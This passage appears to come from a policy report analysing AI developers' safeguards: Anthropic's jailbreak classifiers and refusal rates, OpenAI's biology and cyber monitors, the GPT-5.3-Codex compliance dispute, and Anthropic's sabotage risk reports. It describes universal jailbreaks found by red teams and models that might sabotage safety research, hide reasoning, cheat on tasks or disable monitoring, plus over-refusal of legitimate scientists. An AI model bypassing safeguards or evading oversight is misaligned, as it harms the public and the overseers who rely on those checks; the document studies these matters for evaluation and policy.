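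They compared four systems, counting a flaw as high-risk if an attack got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk flaws found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
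| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports extra computing of roughly 1 percent for traffic on Opus 4, down from 23.7 percent. The two sets of figures agree fairly well, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is about 0.8.

Anthropic also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, but that figure compares 0.05 percent with 0.38 percent in January 2025, which was measured with different classifiers and on different traffic. In the table, refusals fall from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, or about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05 percent comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. The safeguards came to need far less computing, while the refusal rate was already very low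 and changed little.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who is wrongly refused. Most people never ask a question that resembles weapons work, so nearly all the wrong refusals fall on biologists and chemists. The 21.5 percent of advanced biology questions that a repaired classifier blocked in 2025 reflects their experience better than the 0.05 percent average does. Cunningham and colleagues also noted that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

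### What testers have found

In a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Anthropic warned that these results might overstate how well the system it was about to use would hold up, because the production classifiers were smaller and it had tuned them to refuse less.

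Testers from outside the programme had more success. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, found a universal jailbreak of Opus 4's safeguards in a six-hour test. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish how much useful detail the jailbreak would have given a weapon-maker. Anthropic acknowledged that its bounty programme and other red teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and said it had fixes for all of them.

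The same gap appeared with the two-stage system of 2026. No single attack from the bounty programme answered all the target questions in enough detail, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme attracts capable people, but apparently not the most capable attackers working at full effort. A developer that had to stop the experts too might need a lower blocking threshold, and would then refuse more harmless requests.

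Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak in the final system after about 1,736 hours of attacks. They present it as the most robust of the four systems, but the numbers are too small to rank them with confidence. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found an average of between three and four high-risk flaws in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards during the work. They thank FAR.AI and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes for attacking various versions of the system.

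Successful attacks also tend to make the model's answers worse. One attack cut Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science from 74 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32 percent. Someone who bypassed the safeguards to build a weapon might therefore get worse advice than the model could otherwise give, though Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find methods that reduce the quality of the answers less.

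Anthropic kept using the safeguards prompted by Claude Opus 4 for later models. In February 2026, its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, was running under the ASL-3 protections, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Sonnet 4, from May 2025, was still the most capable model with only ASL-2 protections, so Anthropic had put every stronger model since then under ASL-3. The company rated the remaining risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". In March 2026 it was still offering rewards for universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026).

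### The work inside the company

Anthropic can measure how much computing its classifiers use and how many refusals they cause. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, has described another burden, the work the classifiers created. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve Claude, keep those systems fast and cheap, and rework them whenever the classifiers changed. Other staff handled complaints from customers whose requests the classifiers wrongly blocked, and decided whether to grant exemptions. Cloud companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers under the same rules.

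Much of this work fell to busy people with other priorities and their own views about what is dangerous. The executive in charge of the policy met regularly with many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this level of protection without a policy very much like its scaling policy, because the policy made the goal official and gave people a reason to cooperate.

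He is nevertheless quite unsure that the goal deserved so much of the company's effort. Strong protection on a few topics may be worth less than moderate protection on many. The people who built and ran these safeguards could have worked on other risks instead, though the value of that work is hard to quantify. He considers misuse of this kind less serious than the worst that AI might bring.

The running cost of the safeguards has fallen less than their computing cost. If computing were the whole of C, the total cost of crossing, the drop from 23.7 to 1 percent would cut the evidence a developer needs before declaring to about a twenty-fourth of what it was. But C also includes reviewing exemptions and answering complaints, which didn't become 24 times cheaper. Some of the organisational work only had to be done once, though. After Anthropic had built the classifiers into its systems and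 set up a process for exemptions, it could extend them to the next model with much less effort.

### Whether readiness changed the decision

The order of events fits the argument for building safeguards early. By January 2025, before Anthropic decided to protect its next model, it had a version of the classifiers whose drawbacks were known and tolerable. When tests of Opus 4 gave ambiguous results, the company could activate the safeguards and release the model immediately. Without them, its policy would have required it either to hold Opus 4 back or to argue that the model was still comfortably below the threshold.

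According to Karnofsky, more than nine months after activating the safeguards for Opus 4, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. An unprepared company under commercial pressure could have used such inconclusive evidence to argue that Opus 4 was safe. Anthropic didn't, and one plausible reason is that its safeguards were already built and easy to put in place.

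Anthropic's own caution may also explain why it was willing to turn the safeguards on. It decided to protect its next model before anyone had tested that model, and this was the same decision as finishing the safeguards early. A company careful enough to prepare in advance is probably also careful about how it interprets its tests, so the preparation may have been a sign of Anthropic's willingness and not a cause of it. The wording of the policy also mattered, because it required Anthropic to show that a model was safe enough for ASL-2. A developer whose policy triggers safeguards only after it has shown a model to be dangerous could have had the same classifiers ready and left them off.

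Anthropic's decisions in the months after activation are perhaps more telling. The company had said that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. The evidence stayed inconclusive, and Anthropic kept the protections and extended them to its later models, while the computing power they required fell. A developer with a low C should behave this way, but the later models were also more capable, which would have pushed Anthropic in the same direction. Publishing a safeguards report also had an effect, because staff who proposed loosening a safeguard knew, as Karnofsky recalls, that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

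Anthropic did not use the safeguards on every model once they were ready. It left them off Sonnet 4, a widely used model, because tests showed smaller gains. The extra computing may also have been a reason, but Anthropic cited only the test results. It also hasn't said how long Opus 4 was finished before its release or how much the classifiers cost to build, so outsiders can't work out how much delay the early start avoided.

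The closest comparison is ASL-4, the next level up, for which Anthropic had no safeguards ready. When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete reported that the company might have abandoned an early promise about that level, though Anthropic had noted the change in a marked-up copy of its policy. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, remembers urgency and focus on the way to ASL-3, and heavy pressure to find that models fell short of ASL-4. Both cases involve the same company and policy, so the contrast is some evidence that having safeguards ready made the difference. But it is one person's recollection, and he led the 2026 rewrite that removed the source of the pressure.

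## OpenAI's High-level safeguards for biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic's experience covers one kind of danger. OpenAI has gone through a similar process for two, treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Each time, it warned several weeks ahead that such a model was coming, then turned on safeguards without proof that the model had the dangerous ability. In the cybersecurity case, however, OpenAI's policy mentioned a kind of safeguard that the company did not have ready, and a watchdog accused it of breaking the law by releasing the model anyway.

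### What OpenAI requires at High

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High threshold for biology if it meaningfully helps novices. It reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

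The framework contains two provisions that favour building safeguards early. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even if it has not yet formally determined that it will. It also expects to reuse safeguards, so that most releases will need few new ones.

The safeguards must meet a loose standard, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a body of internal leaders, advises on whether they do. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this standard "super vague" because the same words would fit any level of danger. OpenAI lists examples of suitable safeguards in an appendix but does not treat them as a checklist.

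### Biology: ChatGPT agent

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability level in biology. Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the company thought its safeguards would need "near perfection", with human reviewers quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

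OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, 29 days later, but the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) traces its safeguards to more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk. OpenAI had also put early versions of them on several existing models that it considered below the threshold, including o3. This let the company improve the automated systems and fix problems in how its human reviewers worked before the safeguards became mandatory.

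The new model was only a little more capable than o3. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found it roughly equal to o3 on tasks that don't require many sources, and better on those that do. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the new model answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but its earlier models had been close to the capability threshold, and it thought that small improvements could add up to crossing it.

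OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent as High when most of the required safeguards were already running. This fits the argument for building safeguards early, since an unprepared company could easily have given the agent the same classification as o3. But OpenAI had also told the public a month before that a High model was coming, and Anthropic had activated its own protections in May, so the declaration was less awkward than it might have been for the first company to make one.

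As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed, actionable help with "dual-use" biology, meaning work that could be used for medicine or for weapons. A fast classifier checks all of the agent's traffic for biology and passes anything biological to a slower reasoning model, which decides what kind of content it is and whether the user may see it. Human reviewers and automated systems also look for suspicious accounts, which OpenAI can ban and, in extreme cases, report to the police.

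Several groups attacked these safeguards before the release:

- Sixteen experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent in 179 submissions. Sixteen of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.
- FAR.AI spent 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities. It thought the system more resistant than comparable models, but warned that the protection relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools.
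- The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks over four rounds of testing, with access to the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI patched all seven.

OpenAI also asked people without a biology background questions about producing two dangerous agents. Some could use ChatGPT agent, while the rest had only a search engine and other ordinary resources. The group with ChatGPT agent had a higher average score for one of the dangerous agents (50.5 percent versus 44.7 percent) and a slightly lower one for the other (36.9 percent versus 37.8 percent). OpenAI had designed the test to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one.

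To check enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of the testers' traffic through its normal review process, and reviewers banned every active tester. This is a good result for detection, but people who spend their working day trying to extract weapons advice are easier to spot than someone who asks a few questions a week.

OpenAI's framework requires security controls that meet the High standard as well as protection against misuse, but the security controls are harder to assess. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary from the week after the release, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether its controls met the standard. In the system card, OpenAI lists access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring, but does not claim that they meet it. The commentary adds that outsiders would find such a claim almost impossible to disprove. This criticism shows a gap in what OpenAI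 disclosed, but doesn't establish that the controls were missing.

OpenAI then reused the safeguards for later models. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, it also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The following February, OpenAI applied the same biology safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, although its scores on the biology tests were mostly similar to its predecessor's. Once OpenAI had built the first set of safeguards, declaring another model High in biology required little new work.

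### Cybersecurity: GPT-5.3-Codex

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (November 2025), OpenAI judged a new coding model very capable at cybersecurity but below High, and said it expected the rapid gains to continue. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025), it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' success rate on hacking puzzles had risen from 27 to 76 percent in three months.

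OpenAI's next coding model also fell short of High, according to the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*. GPT-5.3-Codex followed on 5 February 2026, 57 days after the public warning in December. OpenAI says the safeguards took months of intensive work, so here too the work began before that warning or very soon after it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company made the decision. OpenAI had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It had a test for each skill, with a threshold score. Earlier models had failed at least one of the tests, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

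GPT-5.3-Codex improved on its predecessor mostly in one test, where it completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, up from 8. It matched its predecessor on professional hacking puzzles and did slightly better at exploiting flaws in web applications (90 percent against 87). In one of the network attacks, it detected that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how the program operated and used that to break in. Earlier models had needed someone to give them the key memory addresses.

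OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary for High but not sufficient, since the simulated networks lack the active defenders and clutter of real ones. A near-final version of the model also solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's own test of long, multi-stage attacks. A developer could have relied on that result to place the model below the threshold, but OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was High.

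Much of the design of OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards came from its biology safeguards. A classifier again detects the relevant topic, and a reasoning model sorts the content into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use and harmful actions. OpenAI can block a response or send the request to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. It also tracks each account over time, with strikes and expert review, because it found that serious cyber risk shows up more in whole campaigns than in single requests. This reuse supports the earlier point that monitoring systems and staff can carry over from one danger to another even when the classifier can't.

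Testers had more success in cybersecurity than in biology. In one exercise, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the reasoning monitor and found six complete ones, or one every 229 hours. OpenAI noticed that the more skilled groups needed less time. In another exercise, which took 2,151 hours, testers submitted 279 cases that they thought the monitor should have blocked, and experts confirmed 132. The UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak that used a single message in about ten hours. The jailbreak succeeded on about 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each.

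OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release and said it would fix them. It argued that the monitor is only one layer, that an attacker who gets past it can still lose their account, and that finding such a jailbreak takes a lot of effort. The testers had also used older models and earlier monitor settings. Even so, OpenAI had patched all seven of the institute's attacks on the biology safeguards, but now released a High model before fixing known universal jailbreaks of its monitor. It used the phrase "sufficiently minimize" in both decisions.

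### Vetted access as a way to cut running costs

A developer that can identify the legitimate experts its filter hinders can exempt them and keep their business while still applying the filter to everyone else. OpenAI opened such a program for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

The programme covers work such as penetration testing (attacking a client's system with permission to find its weaknesses), taking malware apart to study it, and cryptography research. Users must log in to use the model's advanced cyber abilities. They then have access by default, under monitoring, but those who often use high-risk functions must verify their identity to keep it. Verified users are still monitored and can lose access if they keep asking for help with clearly harmful actions.

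OpenAI's system card is somewhat unclear about what unverified users can access. OpenAI writes in one part that logged-in users have the advanced abilities by default, and in another that it trained the model to withhold high-risk information and give the most helpful safe answer instead.

In *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, OpenAI predicted that the monitors would affect a "very small portion of traffic". As with Anthropic's refusal rates, the average doesn't show that specialists, such as penetration testers, bear more of the burden than ordinary developers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers working on cyber defence, a further, voluntary cost of treating the model as High.

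Vetting could produce the drop in running cost that made such a difference in the earlier worked example. If $2.8 billion of the original $3 billion is lost business from legitimate experts, and vetting keeps three quarters of that business at a cost of $100 million, the running cost falls to $1 billion. These figures are again illustrative, but they show why a developer might invest in identity checks before it needs them.

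Vetted access came later in biology, where OpenAI was still building a programme when it released ChatGPT agent. It planned to give vetted customers in fields such as biodefence detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking anything that amounted to making a weapon. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, according to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). On 29 May it launched a programme that gives vetted researchers and government agencies free access to its most powerful biology model, the Miami Herald reported. The first participants are organisations working on biological defence, from early detection to medical countermeasures, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

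Vetting also creates new ways for the safeguards to fail. OpenAI acknowledges that a malicious user might pass the checks, that the company it hires to verify identities might make mistakes, and that banned users might return under new names. In biology, OpenAI also has to rely on the security of the institutions it admits. Vetting a few laboratories is a much smaller task than vetting many scattered security workers, some of whom are freelancers or students.

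OpenAI nevertheless offered Trusted Access again with GPT-5.5. In late April 2026, it argued that access to advanced AI tools should depend partly on who the user is, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, puts wider access to defensive tools for trusted users first among its five goals.

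### Why filters are harder to aim in cybersecurity

OpenAI's own test results suggest that it can distinguish dangerous requests from legitimate ones better in biology than in cybersecurity. The figures below for the second-stage monitor come from deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that got past an earlier version.

| | Biology (ChatGPT agent) | Cybersecurity (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
|---|---|---|
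| Public warning | 18 June 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
| Release as High | 17 July 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| Dangerous content the monitor caught | 84% | 78% of requests, 89% of answers |
| Monitor's alarms that were correct | 65% | 37% for requests, 24% for answers |
| Universal jailbreaks found before release | 7, all patched | 6 by OpenAI's testers, with fixes to follow, and 1 by the UK institute |
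| Vetted access | planned | open on release day |

For every 100 dangerous answers in its test set, the cybersecurity monitor would catch 89 and flag about 280 acceptable ones. The biology monitor would catch 84 and flag about 46 acceptable ones. This comparison is rough because the share of flags that are correct depends on how many dangerous examples each test set contains, which OpenAI didn't publish. These figures don't apply to ordinary traffic, where most conversations never reach the second stage.

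But there is reason to expect a real difference. Some biology requests have almost no innocent explanation, such as asking for help getting around the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI can block these for everybody. A larger group of requests could serve either vaccine research or a weapon, and here OpenAI's filter is broad, withholding detailed help from the general public. This is practical because few of its customers work with dangerous viruses, and those who do mostly belong to institutions that OpenAI can check.

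In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers ask for the same things. Someone who wants to repair a system has to find the vulnerability first, and often has to write a working exploit to prove that it matters. The request is legitimate if the system's owner has given permission, but its text may contain no evidence of that. OpenAI's category of harmful actions depends on permission, because it covers unauthorised or destructive actions on other people's systems. A better classifier would help only when the wording or the surrounding activity shows that the user is an attacker. An identity check adds information that the classifier doesn't have, although a verified professional can still attack someone without permission.

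Overblocking also does more harm in cybersecurity than in biology. A security team that can't use the model may leave a flaw unrepaired, which helps attackers who have other tools. In December, OpenAI said that no system could completely prevent misuse in cybersecurity without severely harming defensive work. US government testers did such work with GPT-5.3-Codex, finding previously unknown bugs in real software that they planned to disclose responsibly. The biology safeguards can also slow useful research, but OpenAI was willing to err on the side of refusing there.

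An attacker can also split an operation into small steps that look harmless, and OpenAI admits that it has studied this problem too little. Its main defence is the running record of each account, but reviewers who must sort through many false alarms will take longer to find a real attacker.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

If OpenAI uses a model with High cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally, its framework also requires safeguards in case the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims OpenAI didn't intend. The concern is that a model skilled at hacking could disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control it.

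Within days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The claim had legal weight because California's SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the company said it was confident that it had complied. It argued that the extra safeguards apply only if a model combines High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group supported its conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

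OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had added a note to the system card saying that it had "recently realized" this and would clarify the wording in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

The wording mostly favours the Midas Project. The framework's table lists risks in one column and required safeguards in another. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", comes from the risks column, in a description of how a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls might cause harm. OpenAI reasonably reads the requirement in light of the risk it addresses, but the requirement itself contains no such condition.

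OpenAI's reading is harder to accept because the framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously among the arguments the company may use to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. This suggests that the requirement also applies to models that lack autonomy. OpenAI would still have had to argue in a safeguards report on misalignment that its model lacked autonomy. In the system card, it admitted that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for such a report, because the monitoring reviews what the model did after the fact and can't stop it.

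The separate entry for long-range autonomy is less clear. It calls for a misalignment report if a model has High capability in any category. OpenAI could say that this covers only models with long-range autonomy, while critics could say that it covers every High model.

It is also uncertain whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI took the results on simulated networks as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy, and the US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. However, the model failed completely on Irregular's multi-stage challenges. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour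 but a strong ability to sabotage AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains weaken safety arguments based on what a model can't do.

OpenAI used two standards of proof for GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because imperfect tests had not shown any. It had finished the safeguards required for High cybersecurity capability but was still developing those that long-range autonomy might have required, including monitoring that could stop a model while it was misbehaving.

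This is close to what we would expect from the avoidance incentive, and comparing two findings about one model in one release avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies. It doesn't prove that readiness decided the matter. OpenAI had threshold scores for cyber skills but none for autonomy, so there was no autonomy score for the model to reach, and OpenAI may always have intended the requirement to mean what it now says it means. But a company that finds an ambiguity in its own rule just when following the rule would be burdensome should expect suspicion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

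The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Penalties under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars. In the worked example, a one-week delay cost the developer $200 million, so a fine in the millions would add very little to the expected cost of staying quiet.

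## Anthropic's written risk case for AI research capability

One of the missing safeguards in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was largely a written argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy required a similar document at one of its thresholds, and the company practised writing it in 2025, before any of its models had reached that threshold. Writing such a document takes staff time but turns no customers away, whereas classifiers have to screen every request for as long as a model is on sale.

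### The affirmative case

The threshold concerned AI research. A model that could do much of an AI developer's research might speed up progress so much that the developer's methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer worked. It would also write much of the developer's code, giving it opportunities to tamper with safety research or the training of later models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set two levels of AI research capability. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth in models' capabilities.

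At the lower level, Anthropic had to give the model's weights ASL-3 protection and write an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The case had to cover the model's abilities, the evidence about its goals, and safeguards such as monitoring. Claude Opus 4's weights already had ASL-3 protection, so from May 2025 the affirmative case was the only requirement for this level that Anthropic still had to meet.

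### A practice run on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its first attempt at a written risk case, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described it as practice for obligations that might come later, since Anthropic had determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold. They knew of no other frontier developer that had written a complete case of this kind. They wanted to find out early what problems would come up, look for gaps in Anthropic's existing safeguards, and try out a process of internal and external review.

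*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the analysis for the first case took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages. Suppose a developer started such a document only after finding its model over the threshold, and held the model back for six months while writing it. At the worked example's $200 million a week, it would lose about $5.2 billion, more than the $4 billion it stood to lose by keeping quiet. Even a safeguard that is only a document can therefore create a strong avoidance incentive if nobody has written it in advance.

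The subject of the pilot was sabotage, meaning actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Harm that people deliberately cause with a model was outside its scope. Anthropic (2025) defended three general claims about Opus 4:

- it was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks
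- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next

Anthropic then examined nine ways in which sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as a model quietly doing poor safety research, corrupting the training data of its successors, or influencing decisions inside a government. For each one, it listed the factors that made the outcome unlikely and rated their strength. It concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

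Anthropic also listed findings that would undermine the conclusion, such as a large jump in reasoning ability or evidence that a model could defeat the tests of its goals. The pilot covered only Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1, and two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, already fell outside its conditions when it came out. A case like this goes out of date with almost every significant release, so the work continues after the first version is written.

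### A report for every stronger model

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it decided to make these reports routine. Its automated tests were no longer much use for showing that a model was below the threshold, because Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had crossed it. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

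In the model's system card, Anthropic then committed to writing a sabotage report, to the standard of the affirmative case, for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It explained that this would keep it in compliance with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases" near the threshold, and that it no longer expected its tests for that threshold to provide much evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, took this to mean that Anthropic would in effect treat later models as past the autonomy threshold.

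Anthropic did not write a full report for Opus 4.5. It did a preliminary audit of the model's goals and said it could make at least as strong an argument as it had for Opus 4.

The first model under the new commitment was Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic again judged the model to be below the threshold, but it called the evidence more tenuous than for any earlier model and described itself as in a "gray zone". One test asked the model to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of supporting tools and at most 190-fold with the standard set.

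Anthropic based its ruling mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked whether three months of better tools and prompting would probably turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the five who said yes had given other answers that seemed to conflict, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it recorded the result as zero out of 16. Anthropic did not describe any follow-up with the eleven who had said no.

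Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the model's launch. The company compared its caution with how it had handled the biological weapons risk from Opus 4 in May 2025, but this time it concluded that the model was below the threshold and supplied the safeguard anyway.

Anthropic's reasoning had also changed since the pilot. Its first claim about Opus 4 was that the model's abilities were limited. For Opus 4.6, the first three of its four claims were about the model's goals: Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals, its tests had found none, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. The limits of the model's abilities came last. As models improve, a developer has to rely more on evidence about a model's goals, which is harder to check than evidence about its abilities.

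### What the reviewers disputed

METR and an internal Anthropic team that specialises in finding flaws in such arguments reviewed the pilot report. Both had access to unpublished evidence, and both agreed with the conclusion but doubted parts of the argument. METR's main objection, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was that Opus 4 might be able to do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic may have been too confident in what it learned from reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's comments. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three and nine.

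The disagreements over Opus 4.6 were more serious. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but raised major objections. METR thought Anthropic had not examined closely enough whether the model might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. It also knew of minor misbehaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that Anthropic's assessment of the model's goals had missed. It was not certain that Opus 4.6 would be unable to hide dangerous goals.

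METR's other major objection was to the survey. It didn't believe that asking 16 employees would reliably reveal new dangerous abilities, and it worried that the follow-up had pressured those who said yes. It thought tests that could set an upper limit on the model's abilities were still feasible and urged Anthropic to build them.

METR also said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer assessing the model's safety before release would not have had that evidence. METR's formal review began on 11 February, after the launch, so it could not have delayed or prevented the model's release. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, although METR reported only one small rewording and wants to end the veto in future.

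### What the document buys

A developer has little reason to argue about whether a model needs a safeguard this cheap. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a developer with a practised team can write a report for $5 million. Given the $4 billion loss in the worked example, the report would be worth the money if the chance that the model was over the threshold exceeded about 1 in 800. At that price, a developer may as well write one for every strong model, as Anthropic chose to do. Anthropic made this commitment less than a month after finishing the pilot, which fits the argument for early preparation.

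But the document is cheap only if the honest conclusion is reassuring. If Anthropic had found the risk unacceptable, the policy would have required it to reduce the risk, which might mean stronger monitoring, different training or a halt. If there is a 10 percent chance of such a finding and the remedy costs $2.2 billion, the expected cost of writing the report is $225 million, and the report is worth writing only if the developer thinks the model is more than 5.6 percent likely to be over the threshold. The incentive to avoid an unwelcome finding would also affect the report's contents, because the developer would gain from judging the risk to be low. Anthropic expected to need substantially stronger tests and safeguards for models beyond the threshold.

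The paper also does little to stop a model from doing harm. The protection comes from the monitoring, security and training it describes, most of which Anthropic would have had anyway. Writing it did lead Bowman and colleagues to revise their account of how sabotage might happen, and the work contributed to training changes meant to make later models' written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. METR's recommendations for Opus 4.6 included monitoring a larger share of the model's coding work inside the company. Taking such advice reduces the risk, but the affirmative case didn't oblige Anthropic to take it.

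The required standard was also loose, because the policy referred to "acceptable levels" of risk without defining them. Bowman and colleagues called their pilot a "risk report" rather than the more usual "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, without claiming to have met a target. A red team can show that a classifier fails by getting weapons advice past it, but there is no equivalent test for a written argument. METR found significant flaws in the reasoning about Opus 4.6 but still agreed with the conclusion, based partly on its own knowledge.

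The reports' main value may be to outsiders, who learn what the developer believes and why. The commentary *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* found the pilot's conclusion unsurprising but considered the precedent important. But once compliance no longer depends on knowing whether a model is over the threshold, a developer has less reason to run tests that would show it. Anthropic said that it would keep improving its tests, but it also stopped using several that had become too easy for Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi supported the release but thought the process for reaching such decisions was "breaking down".

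### The redefined threshold

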